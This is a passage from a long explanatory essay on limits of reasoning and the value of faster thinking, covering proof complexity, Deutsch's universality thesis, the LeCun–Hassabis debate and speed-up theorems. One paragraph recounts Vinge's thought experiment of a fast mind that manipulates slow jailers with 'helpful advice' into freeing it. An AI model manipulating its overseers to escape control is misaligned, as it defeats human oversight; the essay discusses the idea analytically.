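Bennett's bound assumes that intelligence consists of learning from few examples, so the time a system takes to think does not count. It also assumes that every definable task is equally likely, which he defends by saying that the environment does not favour any goal. But animals and people do not meet tasks picked at random from all definable ones, and a learner suited to the tasks they do meet might do better than Bennett's. He also says that no real system can reach the bound, because real vocabularies are finite and very large ones could make tasks unmanageable. He concludes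 that AGI will be safer and more limited than people have supposed, but the bound gives no reason to think that the limit is near human level, and better hardware could bring a machine closer to the limit.

### A complete method that is far too slow

Halting and Bennett's bound concern the best any system could do. One complete set of operations can also be much worse than another. The standard example is resolution, a rule for showing that a list of conditions is contradictory. A large class of SAT solvers, the kind of program that settled the Pythagorean triples problem, in effect produces resolution proofs.

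Resolution is a rule for combining conditions, each of which is a list of statements joined by "or". If one condition contains a statement and another contains its denial, resolution removes both and joins what remains. For example, it combines "it rained or the sprinkler was on" and "it did not rain or the road is wet" into "the sprinkler was on or the road is wet". The rule is complete in the sense that if the conditions contradict one another, applying it enough times will always produce an outright contradiction.

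The pigeonhole principle makes a good test. It holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. Take three pigeons, A, B and C, and two holes, and write A1 for "A is in hole 1". Three conditions give every pigeon a hole: "A1 or A2", "B1 or B2" and "C1 or C2". Six more forbid sharing, such as "not A1 or not B1". A proof by resolution then runs as follows:

1. From "not A1 or not B1" and "B1 or B2", get "not A1 or B2".
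2. From "not A1 or not C1" and "C1 or C2", get "not A1 or C2".
3. From line 1 and "not B2 or not C2", get "not A1 or not C2".
4. From lines 2 and 3, get "not A1".
5. From line 4 and "A1 or A2", get "A2".
6. From line 5 and "not A2 or not B2", get "not B2".
7. From line 5 and "not A2 or not C2", get "not C2".
8. From line 6 and "B1 or B2", get "B1".
9. From line 7 and "C1 or C2", get "C1".
10. From line 8 and "not B1 or not C1", get "not C1".
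11. Lines 9 and 10 contradict each other.

The proof rules out A in hole 1, then A in hole 2, and the cases multiply with more holes. Resolution cannot count, as Nordström and de Rezende (2023) point out in *Computability and Complexity*. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no fixed power of the problem's size limits the length of the shortest proof. The length grows exponentially, a stronger result that many writers credit to Haken but that Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, credit to later authors.

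The extension rule lets a proof introduce a new name for a combination of existing statements. Stephen Cook used it in 1976 in *A short proof of the pigeon hole principle using extended resolution*. His method removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. In the small case, it removes pigeon C and hole 2. If A or B was in hole 2, that pigeon moves to the hole C left. The new statement "A is now in hole 1" abbreviates "A1, or both A2 and C1", and the statement for B is defined the same way.

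Both pigeons now have a place, because if A was in hole 2, C must have been in hole 1, and A can move there. They cannot share hole 1 unless two pigeons shared a hole before the move. So if three pigeons fitted into two holes, two would fit into one, which is impossible.

With a hundred holes, the same step turns 101 pigeons in 100 holes into 100 pigeons in 99 holes, then 99 in 98, and so on. For n holes, each stage requires checking every pair of pigeons in every hole, so the number of steps per stage grows like n³. There are about n stages, so the length of the whole proof grows like n⁴. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) reduces this to n³ in a standard proof format that also permits new names.

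The table compares these growth rates without constant factors, so its entries are not the lengths of actual proofs. For resolution it uses 2^n, the main factor in the length of the simplest known proofs. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* describes these proofs as almost the best possible.

| Holes (n) | Conditions to refute | Resolution, 2^n | Cook, n⁴ | Grosof and colleagues, n³ |
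|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 561 | 1,024 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 2,193 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| 20 | 4,221 | about 1 million | 160,000 | 8,000 |
| 50 | 63,801 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 6.25 million | 125,000 |
| 100 | 505,101 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 100 million | 1 million |

Cook's method looks worse than plain resolution at ten holes, and the two are level at sixteen. At a hundred holes, a computer that performed a billion steps a second would need a tenth of a second for Cook's method and about 40 trillion years for plain resolution. A thousandfold speed-up would let Cook's method handle between five and six times as many holes in the same time, but would let plain resolution handle only ten more, because 2^10 is about a thousand.

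### Which additions help

Adding the extension rule to resolution can cut the time a proof takes from trillions of years to a tenth of a second, even though the rule proves nothing that resolution could not already prove. Both are deduction in Peirce's classification, so the rule would not count as a new mode of reasoning.

Other rules also give short proofs. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) gives them in Frege systems, the ordinary textbook systems of propositional logic. *Boolean Satisfiability* (Hirsch, 2026) teaches cutting planes, a method that turns "true" into 1 and "false" into 0 and does arithmetic. With this method, a proof can count pigeons without working out which one is where. In the small case, A1 + B1, A1 + C1 and B1 + C1 are each at most 1. Adding the three gives 2(A1 + B1 + C1) ≤ 3. Halving gives A1 + B1 + C1 ≤ 1.5, and since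 the sum is a whole number, hole 1 holds at most one pigeon. The same is true of hole 2, so the holes hold at most two pigeons, but there are three.

According to *Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007), the short proofs then known in logical systems of the usual kind all used extension, substitution or "cut", the rule for proving a lemma and then using it. Such rules can bring in formulas that are not part of the original problem. People do much the same when they solve a hard problem by finding the right concept for it.

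But adding a rule does not always help. In *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, Braun (2026) studied resolution with added XOR reasoning, which can handle whether sums are odd or even. His preprint, written with substantial help from Claude and GPT models, shows that this system still needs exponentially many lines to prove a version of the pigeonhole principle that writes the number of each pigeon's hole in binary. The lower bound becomes large only for enormous cases. With about 4.3 billion holes, a proof needs more than 10^55 lines.

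### Gödel's speed-up

The logician Kurt Gödel announced an even larger effect in 1936. He claimed that some statements have far shorter proofs in arithmetic that covers sets of numbers than in arithmetic that covers only numbers, and that each further step up, to sets of sets and beyond, again makes some proofs far shorter. The reduction can exceed any computable function. Gödel gave no proof. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008) traces the later proofs, by Parikh in 1973 for the first step, by Krajíček in 1989 for all steps, and by Buss in 1994 for the usual language of arithmetic.

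A stronger system can sometimes give a much shorter proof of the same sentence. Take a sound system of arithmetic, meaning one that proves only truths, and a sentence that says "this sentence has no proof in the system shorter than a billion symbols". If the system had such a proof, it would have proved something false, so the sentence is true. The system can prove it by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof of the sentence, but any proof must have at least a billion symbols. A stronger system that can show the first one to be sound can give a short proof by repeating the argument from soundness. Replacing a billion with a vastly larger number that has a short description hardly lengthens this proof.

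The stronger system in Gödel's case also proves statements that the weaker one cannot, so its advantage is not only speed. A later example comes closer to a difference in speed alone. Primitive recursive arithmetic builds every function from loops whose length is fixed before they start. A system called IΣ₁ also allows induction on statements of the form "there is a number such that ...". IΣ₁ proves no new equations between the functions of primitive recursive arithmetic, but according to *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* it can shorten proofs by more than any exponential. Growth of that kind resembles a tower of powers: 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then a number with 19,729 digits. Some richer systems do not shorten proofs significantly more than IΣ₁ does, so here too it matters what is added.

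### What follows from "no new mode is needed"

If a list of operations is complete only as a classification, we can't infer from it what anyone can or cannot do. If it is complete as an instruction set for some class of problems, adding operations doesn't make any more problems in that class solvable *in principle*. Resolution is complete in this second sense for detecting contradictions in lists of conditions, and a universal machine is complete in this sense for computation. Nobody has shown that Jennings's eight modes are, and whether human minds are is a separate dispute.

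Completeness guarantees very little when time is limited. Someone who has only resolution cannot refute the hundred-hole case of the pigeonhole problem in a century, while someone who also has the extension rule can do it in a morning on an ordinary computer. If both started with resolution alone and one thought of adding the rule, that person would look to the other like a different kind of thinker, although each could in principle check everything the other did.

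Longer proofs are also less reliable. Suppose a reasoner makes an average of one mistake per million steps and does not check its work. By the rough figures for thirty holes, a plain resolution proof takes about 1.07 billion steps and would contain about a thousand mistakes. Cook's proof takes 810,000 steps and has a 44% chance of containing none. Checking would make both proofs more reliable, but it also takes time.

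To prove a limit on what can be done within a budget, one would have to prove that no further rule could shorten the work much. Nobody has done this even for propositional logic. Logicians have not proved that any family of true formulas needs very long proofs once the extension rule is available, nor have they proved that short proofs always exist.

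## Whether human reasoning is already complete

David Deutsch thinks the human mind is complete as an instruction set for explaining things. He argues that a person could understand anything that any other being could, even an alien or a machine that thought faster or remembered more. He makes this argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* and defends it in *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel.

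The claim is about what is possible in principle. When Deutsch says that an artificial mind would be no more "fundamentally intelligent" than a person, he means that both would be capable of the same types of cognition, which for him include science, art, falling in love, and being good or evil.

### Two kinds of universality

Half of the argument is about hardware. Deutsch says a brain can carry out the steps of any program, as a universal Turing machine can, so it can in principle compute whatever any other device can compute. He thinks its only hardware limits are speed and memory. Some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. But Deutsch thinks people can add more speed and memory. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use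 the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

He gives a similar answer to the idea that some thoughts need special hardware. Suppose one part of the brain produces love or mathematical insight, and someone is born without that part. It normally affects the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. The person could be fitted with a device that does the same job by working out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust.

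The other half is about explanation. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In the book, Deutsch replies that if our brains are too slow or too small, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we could not understand these parts of reality even with such help, he argues, then the world cannot be explained, a claim he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

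But Rees suggested only that people might be unable to explain these parts of reality, not that no being could. A dog cannot understand prime numbers, yet there is nothing supernatural about them. Deutsch's reply works only if every explainer can explain whatever any other can, which is what he needs to prove.

Deutsch believes this because he thinks the ability to explain comes all at once. He uses the term "jump to universality" for an improvement that suddenly lets a limited system do everything of some kind, as adding NOT gates does for circuits of AND and OR gates. He thinks people made such a jump, so he sees no higher level of explaining for a machine to reach. He is less sure of this than of the rest. He says in the book that other levels of universality are conceivable, and that he only "tentatively" assumes that people's various mental abilities do not come separately.

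Patel tested the idea with the example of a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle without having seen another cat do so. If cats have a limited kind of creativity, he suggested, people might too. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for dealing with unfamiliar places, like the one that steers a wolf around trees it has never seen. Another wolf in the same position would do the same. He added that animals cannot tell stories, and he sees storytelling as the same kind of activity as explaining. A sceptic could still describe people as animals with an inherited program so flexible that they have never noticed its limits.

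### Finite brains

A brain is finite, unlike a universal Turing machine, which has an endless tape. Patel doubted that people could expand their memory and speed as easily as Deutsch assumes. Deutsch generally answers that lacking time or memory is different from lacking the ability to compute something. A computer could never simulate the whole universe, for instance, partly because it would have to simulate itself, but he regards that as a shortage of memory and time. Patel also asked whether a finite amount of matter would limit how much anyone could ever compute. Deutsch guessed that there is no such limit, and said that even if there were, people could still choose what to use the computation for.

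This answers the objection in principle, but it does not show that people could keep up with a faster machine. A pencil or a computer speeds up only the work a person hands over to it. If a computer does nine-tenths of a job instantly and a person does the rest unaided, the whole job goes only ten times faster. To match a mind that ran ten thousand times faster, people would have to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch says they could, but the machine would be ahead until they did.

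The implants raise a more serious problem. If a person "can" understand something because a surgeon could give her a device that lets her understand it, then an ape can too. Deutsch more or less accepts this, since he guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human mind. By that standard, apes are as complete as people, so Deutsch has to rely on his claims about explanation to show that people are already complete.

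### Running a program and finding one

A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but this does not mean it can write one. Similarly, a brain might be able to run the program for understanding a theory but never come up with the theory.

In principle, a person could get round this by writing out every possible string of letters and spaces in order, since any theory that can be put into words would eventually turn up. But there are about 10^143 possible strings of just a hundred characters, so nobody could do this in practice. The person would also have to recognise the right string, which takes understanding.

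Deutsch claims only that nothing makes it impossible for people to find every explanation, not that they will. He told Patel that unlimited horizons do not guarantee progress, and that decline could begin tomorrow. He thinks anyone who believes some explanations are beyond us should explain why, as mathematicians have done for undecidable questions such as the halting problem. But people can say "perhaps our brains are not up to it" about anything. Deutsch compares this to the theory that a robot with a prepared script had replaced Patel a minute earlier, which nobody could refute on the spot either.

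This is good advice for scientists, because a researcher who gives up on a problem without a reason will not solve it. It is weaker as evidence that no limit exists, because a mind that lacked a concept would have trouble explaining which one. Deutsch admits that no experiment could prove his theory wrong.

### Computing and understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. He follows every rule correctly without understanding the conversation. A person who worked through an alien theory line by line might likewise not understand it. Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that he was cleverer with his pencil than without it, but someone can use a pencil to reach an answer and still not understand it.

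Deutsch also distinguishes computing from understanding. He told Patel that if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could write it as f(x) and study its properties even though they could not calculate its values. People can therefore understand things that they cannot compute, and Searle's man is an example of the opposite case. The more these abilities differ, the less Deutsch can conclude from the claim that brains can run any program. It would show that people can compute everything computable, but he would still need the jump to universality to show that they can understand everything.

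### Why people differ

If everyone is a universal explainer, it is surprising that so many people struggle with simple tasks. Patel cited a literacy survey that put 21 to 24% of Americans at the lowest level, where people cannot do tasks like finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these people could learn to explain quantum computing, the field Deutsch founded.

Deutsch said they could. He accepts that brain damage prevents it in some people, but says that if the figure is 24%, the cause is "definitely" software. By software he means roughly what people have learned and what they want. He mentions a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, although nothing about his brain prevents him. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. People whose culture thinks in terms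 of pride and fear instead of logic would have to learn much more than a language before they could understand quantum computers.

Patel then brought up identical twins who grow up in different families. He said their IQ scores have a correlation of 0.8, about the same as one person's scores on different days, which suggests that genes matter a great deal. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere, and that the twins might share some unidentified trait that affects how their parents treat them at three or four. That is possible, but an unidentified trait could explain almost any result, and Deutsch rejects limits on human understanding because people could claim them about anything. He also gives no reason why a hardware problem could not affect 24% of people, when short sight, a physical condition, affects at least as many.

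Still, the twin studies do not refute him, because genes might affect how quickly people learn or how much they can keep in mind, and his theory allows for differences in speed and memory. The survey measured what people could do on the day, which is not evidence of what they could do with unlimited time. But this also means that no one's failure to learn something could count against the theory.

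### LeCun, Hassabis and efficiency

A person who would need ten thousand years to learn quantum theory could learn it in principle, but would not live long enough to do so. Efficiency was central to a public argument in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun said there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people are specialists who only seem general to themselves. He was speaking on The Information Bottleneck's podcast *EP20*, released on 15 December 2025. As an example, he said people play chess badly compared with computers because they cannot search through or remember enough moves.

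Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he said that brains, like the large models behind current AI, are approximate Turing machines, so in theory both can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also impressed that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, even though they play it imperfectly.

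LeCun and three co-authors responded two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and they take Hassabis's general intelligence to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They think people have neither. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they say is far from obvious, people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

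Much of this disagreement comes from using "can" in two senses. Hassabis is talking about what brains can learn in principle, and LeCun about what they can learn with limited resources, so both could be right.

Humans can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible input-output tables, but the same is true of machines. A table that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2^300 rows, or about 2 × 10^90, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Most such tables have no pattern that would let anyone write them in a much shorter form, so no brain or computer could learn one. If general intelligence required the ability to learn any such table, neither brains nor computers could have it.

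Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For example, someone who sees 0, 1, 0, 1 might predict that the next number is 0. But half of all possible continuations begin with 0 and half with 1, so averaged over all of them, this prediction does no better than a guess. In the real world, patterns often continue, and people who expect this do better than people who guess. The theorem implies that a learner has to make assumptions, but not that human assumptions are narrow.

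They add that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. This assumes every task needs separate effort, but a child who learns long multiplication can then solve any of infinitely many multiplication problems.

LeCun himself attributes people's weakness at chess to limited speed and memory, and Deutsch says people can add both. Someone who uses a chess program can play as well as the program, though few people would call that being good at chess.

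Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming for general intelligence and aim instead for systems that can learn to outdo people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure such a system by how quickly it learns. By that measure, a machine that could learn the same things as a person in a tenth of the time would be more intelligent than the person, whereas Deutsch would say that it was only faster.

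### Thoughts that people might be unable to think

Some philosophers think there are truths that people could not grasp however much time they had. On their view, human minds are like circuits without NOT gates. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) sets out several versions of this view and argues against them all.

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls the condition "cognitive closure". In 1989 he defined a mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. He later conjectured that people understand things by breaking them down into simple elements and finding laws for how the elements combine. He thinks consciousness does not arise from the parts of the brain in that way, so it may have a natural explanation that we will never understand. A mind that could understand things in some other way would have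 the extra mode that Jennings says he cannot conceive of. But McGinn's account of human thinking is speculative, and Boudry and colleagues say it has little to do with current cognitive science.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. He thinks people have a "science-forming faculty" that makes science possible but also restricts which theories they can reach. He considers it a truism of biology that such limits exist. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives an evolutionary reason for such limits. If our ancestors did not need to understand the whole universe to survive and have children, natural selection would not have favored brains that used extra energy to do so.

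Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, made a more general argument in 1983. He argued that every finite mind has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be thoughts that people cannot think. He dismissed the idea of a mind without such limits as incoherent. His argument also applies to machines, so it doesn't support the idea of a mind that understands everything. But minds with different structures might have different limits, in which case a machine could have some thoughts that we cannot have and lack some of ours.

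Fodor's conclusion does not follow from the mind's finite structure alone. A universal Turing machine also has a finite structure, yet it can compute anything that any other Turing machine can. Fodor would have to show that the structure of the human mind is more restrictive than that. Pinker's argument has a similar gap, because evolution may have produced a more general ability than our ancestors needed, as it must have for people to be able to learn calculus.

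### What tools add

Boudry and colleagues object that these arguments are about a single brain working without help, whereas scientists rely on tools and on each other. Nobody can see X-rays, but X-ray film turns them into a visible image. No scientist could model the climate unaided, so computers do the calculations. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson was discovered, but physicists as a group do.

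In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. They might report that human brains evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects and will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has changed little since then, but satellite navigation now depends on the theory of curved space-time.

Boudry and colleagues see no end to the ways people can combine tools with other tools. They therefore want anyone who calls something a permanent mystery to show that no combination, including those not yet invented, would bring us closer to solving it. That is a lot to ask, and an endless supply of combinations can still leave something out. For example, no circuit built using only AND and OR gates can compute XOR. The history of science also makes the optimistic view look stronger than it is, because it includes the puzzles people have solved but not the questions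 nobody was able to think of.

Boudry and colleagues leave open the possibility that science will end. If it does meet a limit, they expect progress to become gradually slower and more expensive rather than stop suddenly. If they are right, the limit is on what people can do within a budget, so faster thinking would help, though it would not overcome an absolute limit.

In the online essay *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell argues that tools don't remove one important limit on human reasoning. A notebook can hold 500 variables, but a person can think about only a few at a time, so Towell thinks people will not see a pattern that involves all 500. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which he thinks found patterns too complex for people to grasp.

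Some patterns of this kind are easy to find, though. Whether a list of 500 ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones depends on every item, and knowing 499 of them doesn't help if the last is equally likely to be 1 or 0. But a person can work it out by going down the list and remembering only "odd" or "even". AlphaFold runs on chips that do simple arithmetic, and a person with unlimited time and paper could do the same sums. Towell has a better case about understanding, since someone who did all of AlphaFold's sums by hand would learn a protein's shape but probably not why it had that shape.

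People sometimes learn to calculate with a theory before they understand it. Boudry and colleagues say that beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics even for trivial results, while experts often know roughly what answer to expect before they calculate it. They attribute this partly to metaphors, which can build on one another. The solar system was itself once hard to understand. Isaac Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later compared the atom to the solar system.

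### Four dimensions

Boudry and colleagues distinguish between representing something correctly and grasping it intuitively. They illustrate this with the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Mathematicians can describe a tesseract exactly, but probably none of them can picture one as they would a cube.

Describing a tesseract takes no special talent. Each corner of an ordinary cube has three coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so the cube has eight corners. Each corner of a tesseract has four such coordinates, so the tesseract has sixteen corners. An edge joins two corners that differ in one coordinate, so four edges meet at every corner. Multiplying sixteen by four counts every edge twice, once from each end, so a tesseract has 32 edges.

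The same methods produce results that few people would guess. Suppose a square box four units wide has a circle of radius 1 in each corner, so that neighbouring circles touch. A small circle fits in the middle, touching all four. The centre of each corner circle is one unit across and one unit up or down from the middle of the box, so by Pythagoras's theorem it is √2 away. Subtracting the corner circle's radius gives the small circle a radius of √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

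In three dimensions, with eight balls of radius 1 in a cubic box, the ball in the middle has a radius of √3 − 1, or about 0.73. In four dimensions its radius is √4 − 1, which is exactly 1, so it is as big as the sixteen balls around it. In ten dimensions its radius is about 2.16, but the sides of the box are only 2 units from the middle, so the ball sticks out of the box.

Analogies can give people some feeling for four dimensions as well. Sliding a cardboard letter L around on a table can't turn it into its mirror image, but picking it up and turning it over can. Similarly, a left shoe can't be turned into a right shoe by rotating it in three dimensions, but it could be in four. If a point has coordinates x, y, z and w, where w is its position in the fourth dimension, one kind of half-turn changes x to −x and w to −w and leaves y and z unchanged. An ordinary shoe has w = 0 everywhere, so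 the half-turn only changes x to −x, which produces the shoe's mirror image.

Whether people are closed to four-dimensional geometry depends on what McGinn means by grasping it. If grasping it requires a mental picture, they probably are, though they have still proved theorems about it. If it only requires a theory they can use and reason about, they are not closed to it at all. Lacking a picture still makes some facts harder to discover. A creature that could see in four dimensions might notice at a glance that a left shoe can be rotated into a right one, whereas people first have to think of asking whether it can.

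The example supports Deutsch, but it is an easy case for him. Once people had learned to describe a point in space with three numbers, using four was a small step. McGinn's example is consciousness, and nobody has found a similar step there. That may be because there is no such step that people could understand, or because nobody has thought of one yet.

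## What a faster mind could do that a slower one could not

If people lack an idea they need to understand consciousness, thinking faster might not supply it. Vinge (1993) raised a similar doubt in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and, clearly expecting the answer to be no, asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

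At a million times normal speed, a thousand years of thinking takes just under nine hours. In a passage that Milan quotes, Bostrom similarly says that an emulation of a human brain with a millionfold speed-up would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

Both thought experiments change only a mind's speed. Bostrom's emulation looks superhuman and Vinge's dog does not, so the difference must come from what the two minds can do at normal speed. Someone who could work for a thousand years without ageing would probably achieve a great deal. A dog that lived that long might learn its surroundings in detail, but few people would expect it to discover prime numbers.

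Vinge offers no evidence about dogs, and the obvious evidence is weak. The world has at least half a billion dogs, which together live through a thousand years about every minute, and none has ever shown a human insight. But a dog can pass on very little of what it learns, so many short lives are a poor substitute for one long one. The example supports only the conclusion that if human insight requires an operation dogs lack, more speed will not produce it, just as running a circuit of AND and OR gates faster will not make it compute XOR. Whether people also lack an operation is a separate question.

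Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he found it hard to say what. He allowed that a dog's mind might get further if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

Vinge did not think weak superhumanity would be harmless. Suppose a woman is locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than she does. While they think for one minute, she has almost two years to plan. He had little doubt that she would eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to set her free.

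He also thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed is tens of thousands of years. Elsewhere in the essay he argues that a mind whose capacity never grows would resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At a millionfold speed-up, three thousand years pass in about 26 hours of outside time, so by this reckoning the mind might be repeating itself by its second day.

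A very simple machine must repeat itself if it takes no input and nothing random happens. With twenty bits of memory, it can be in only 1,048,576 states, so it must return to an earlier one within that many steps, and from then on it repeats forever. But a machine with a hundred bits could run at a billion steps a second for 40 trillion years before it had to repeat. A brain stores far more than a hundred bits, so Vinge's tape loop would have to come from running out of new things to think rather than running out of states.

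### Deadlines

A simple formula shows when speed makes a difference. Suppose a task takes C steps and a reasoner takes r steps an hour at normal speed. After a speed-up of s, the reasoner takes s × r steps an hour, so it finishes within T hours if

C ≤ s·r·T

A reasoner that takes 100 steps an hour can finish tasks of up to 1,000 steps within a ten-hour deadline. If it ran fifty times faster, it could also finish tasks of 1,001 to 50,000 steps, but still not longer ones. Without a deadline, the speed-up would change only when the reasoner finishes.

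Some tasks have no C, because the reasoner would never finish them. Someone who left her keys in the car will not find them by searching only the kitchen, even a million times a day.

Computer chess in 1997 fits the formula fairly well. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to a comment on the online essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, programs on home computers needed orders of magnitude more time to play at the level of top players. With ordinary time limits they had ratings of 2400 to 2500, well below Kasparov's. Deep Blue also ran a different program from the home computers, so speed was not the only difference.

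Outside events often limit how long a calculation can usefully take. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) gives the example of a weather forecast, which is worthless if it takes years to calculate but useful if it takes hours. An airbag's control unit determines whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shock wave arrives, which works only if detecting the earthquake, sending the signal and reacting to it together take less time than the wave takes to reach the trains.

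Speed can also change a result, not just produce it sooner. A helmsman who reacts too slowly will oversteer, so the boat swings from side to side. A faster helmsman can follow the same rule and keep the boat straight, because he corrects for where it is pointing now rather than where it was a few seconds ago. The two soon receive different information, so the same rule leads them to take different steps.

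The formula applies only when the reasoner never has to wait. If the task also includes W hours of waiting for the outside world, the reasoner finishes in time only if W + C/(s·r) ≤ T. Suppose a chemist needs 60 days of thinking and 30 days for her reactions to run. If her deadline is 45 days away, a fourfold speed-up is enough, because it cuts the thinking to 15 days. No speed-up would let her meet a 29-day deadline, because the reactions alone take 30 days.

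Bostrom uses a falling teacup to illustrate how slow the world would seem to a fast mind. Someone who thinks at 10,000 times normal speed sees a friend drop the cup, and has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before it lands. Bostrom says the fall would seem to last several hours, but a cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like an hour and a quarter at that speed.

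A faster mind can check the world more often, but this does not make information arrive faster. If a thousand photons a second reach a sensor and a mind checks it a million times a second, about 999 in every thousand checks will find nothing. Sandberg therefore warns that fast decisions may rest on very little data and so may not be better.

### What a millionfold speed-up buys

The value of a speed-up depends on how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. The table illustrates this with combination locks, comparing someone who can try a million settings before a deadline with someone a million times faster, who can try a trillion.

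| Lock | Settings to try | Largest n at normal speed | Largest n, a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dial with n positions | n | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Two dials with n positions each | n² | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Three dials with n positions each | n³ | 100 | 10,000 |
| n on-off switches | 2^n | 19 | 39 |
| n buttons to press in the right order | n! | 9 | 14 |

A millionfold speed-up lets n grow a millionfold with one dial, but only a thousandfold with two. With switches, as with plain resolution proofs, it adds only a fixed number. For switches that number is about twenty, because 2^20 is about a million, and a second millionfold speed-up would add another twenty.

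A small gain in n can still matter a lot. A chess program that examines every line of play multiplies its work by about 35 for each extra move by either side, so a millionfold speed-up would let it look just under four moves further ahead. That might decide most games against an otherwise equal opponent. The figures in the table also hold only if nobody can do better than trying everything. Sandberg points out that solvers do well on many of the SAT problems engineers need to solve, although nobody expects a fast method that works for every SAT problem.

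### Two theorems about speed

Two theorems about Turing machines seem to conflict on whether speed matters. By the linear speed-up theorem, for any Turing machine there is another that solves the same problem in about a tenth of the steps, or a thousandth, if reading the input takes only a small part of the total. By the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, machines with enough extra time can solve problems that machines with less time cannot.

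The linear speed-up theorem relies on more symbols. To run ten times faster than the old machine, the new machine treats sixty squares of the old tape as one square, with a separate symbol for each way those sixty squares could be filled. In six steps it reads the nearby squares, works out what the old machine would do in its next sixty steps, and updates the tape. It also needs about two steps per input symbol at the start to copy the input into the new symbols.

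The new machine takes fewer steps only because each step does far more. If the old machine used three symbols, the new one needs at least 3^60, or about 4 × 10^28, which is more than the number of atoms in a human body.

The proof of the time hierarchy theorem resembles the proof that no program can solve the halting problem. It uses a program D that takes the text of another program and runs that program on its own text. D stops it after n² steps, where n is the length of the text. D answers "no" if the other program has answered "yes" by then, and "yes" otherwise.

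Suppose a program F always gave the same answers as D, but its running time grew more slowly than n². If F's text is long enough, which a programmer can ensure by adding comments, F finishes on its own text in under n² steps. D then gives the opposite answer to F's on that text, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree. D needs somewhat more than n² steps, because it has to imitate the other program and count its steps.

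The theorems do not conflict, because a speed-up of ten or a million is a fixed factor, whereas the time hierarchy theorem compares amounts of time that grow at different rates. Suppose a task takes n³ steps and the reasoner has time for n². A millionfold speed-up in effect cuts the task to n³/1,000,000 steps, which fits in the time available until n exceeds a million. When n is ten million, the task takes ten times too long, and a larger speed-up would only raise the value of n at which the reasoner runs out of time.

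The linear speed-up theorem also depends on counting every step equally, however many symbols the machine has. On some models closer to real computers, including one where a program can access any memory address directly, a large enough fixed factor of extra time does let a machine solve problems it could not solve in the original time.

### One long run or many short ones

A thousand hours of thinking can mean one mind thinking for a thousand hours or a thousand copies thinking for an hour each. For some tasks, these are very different. One example is to start with 3 and repeatedly square the number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, such as 2,021. The first five results are 9, 81, 498, 1,442 and 1,776. Each squaring done this way needs the result of the one before, so the copies cannot do them all at the same time.

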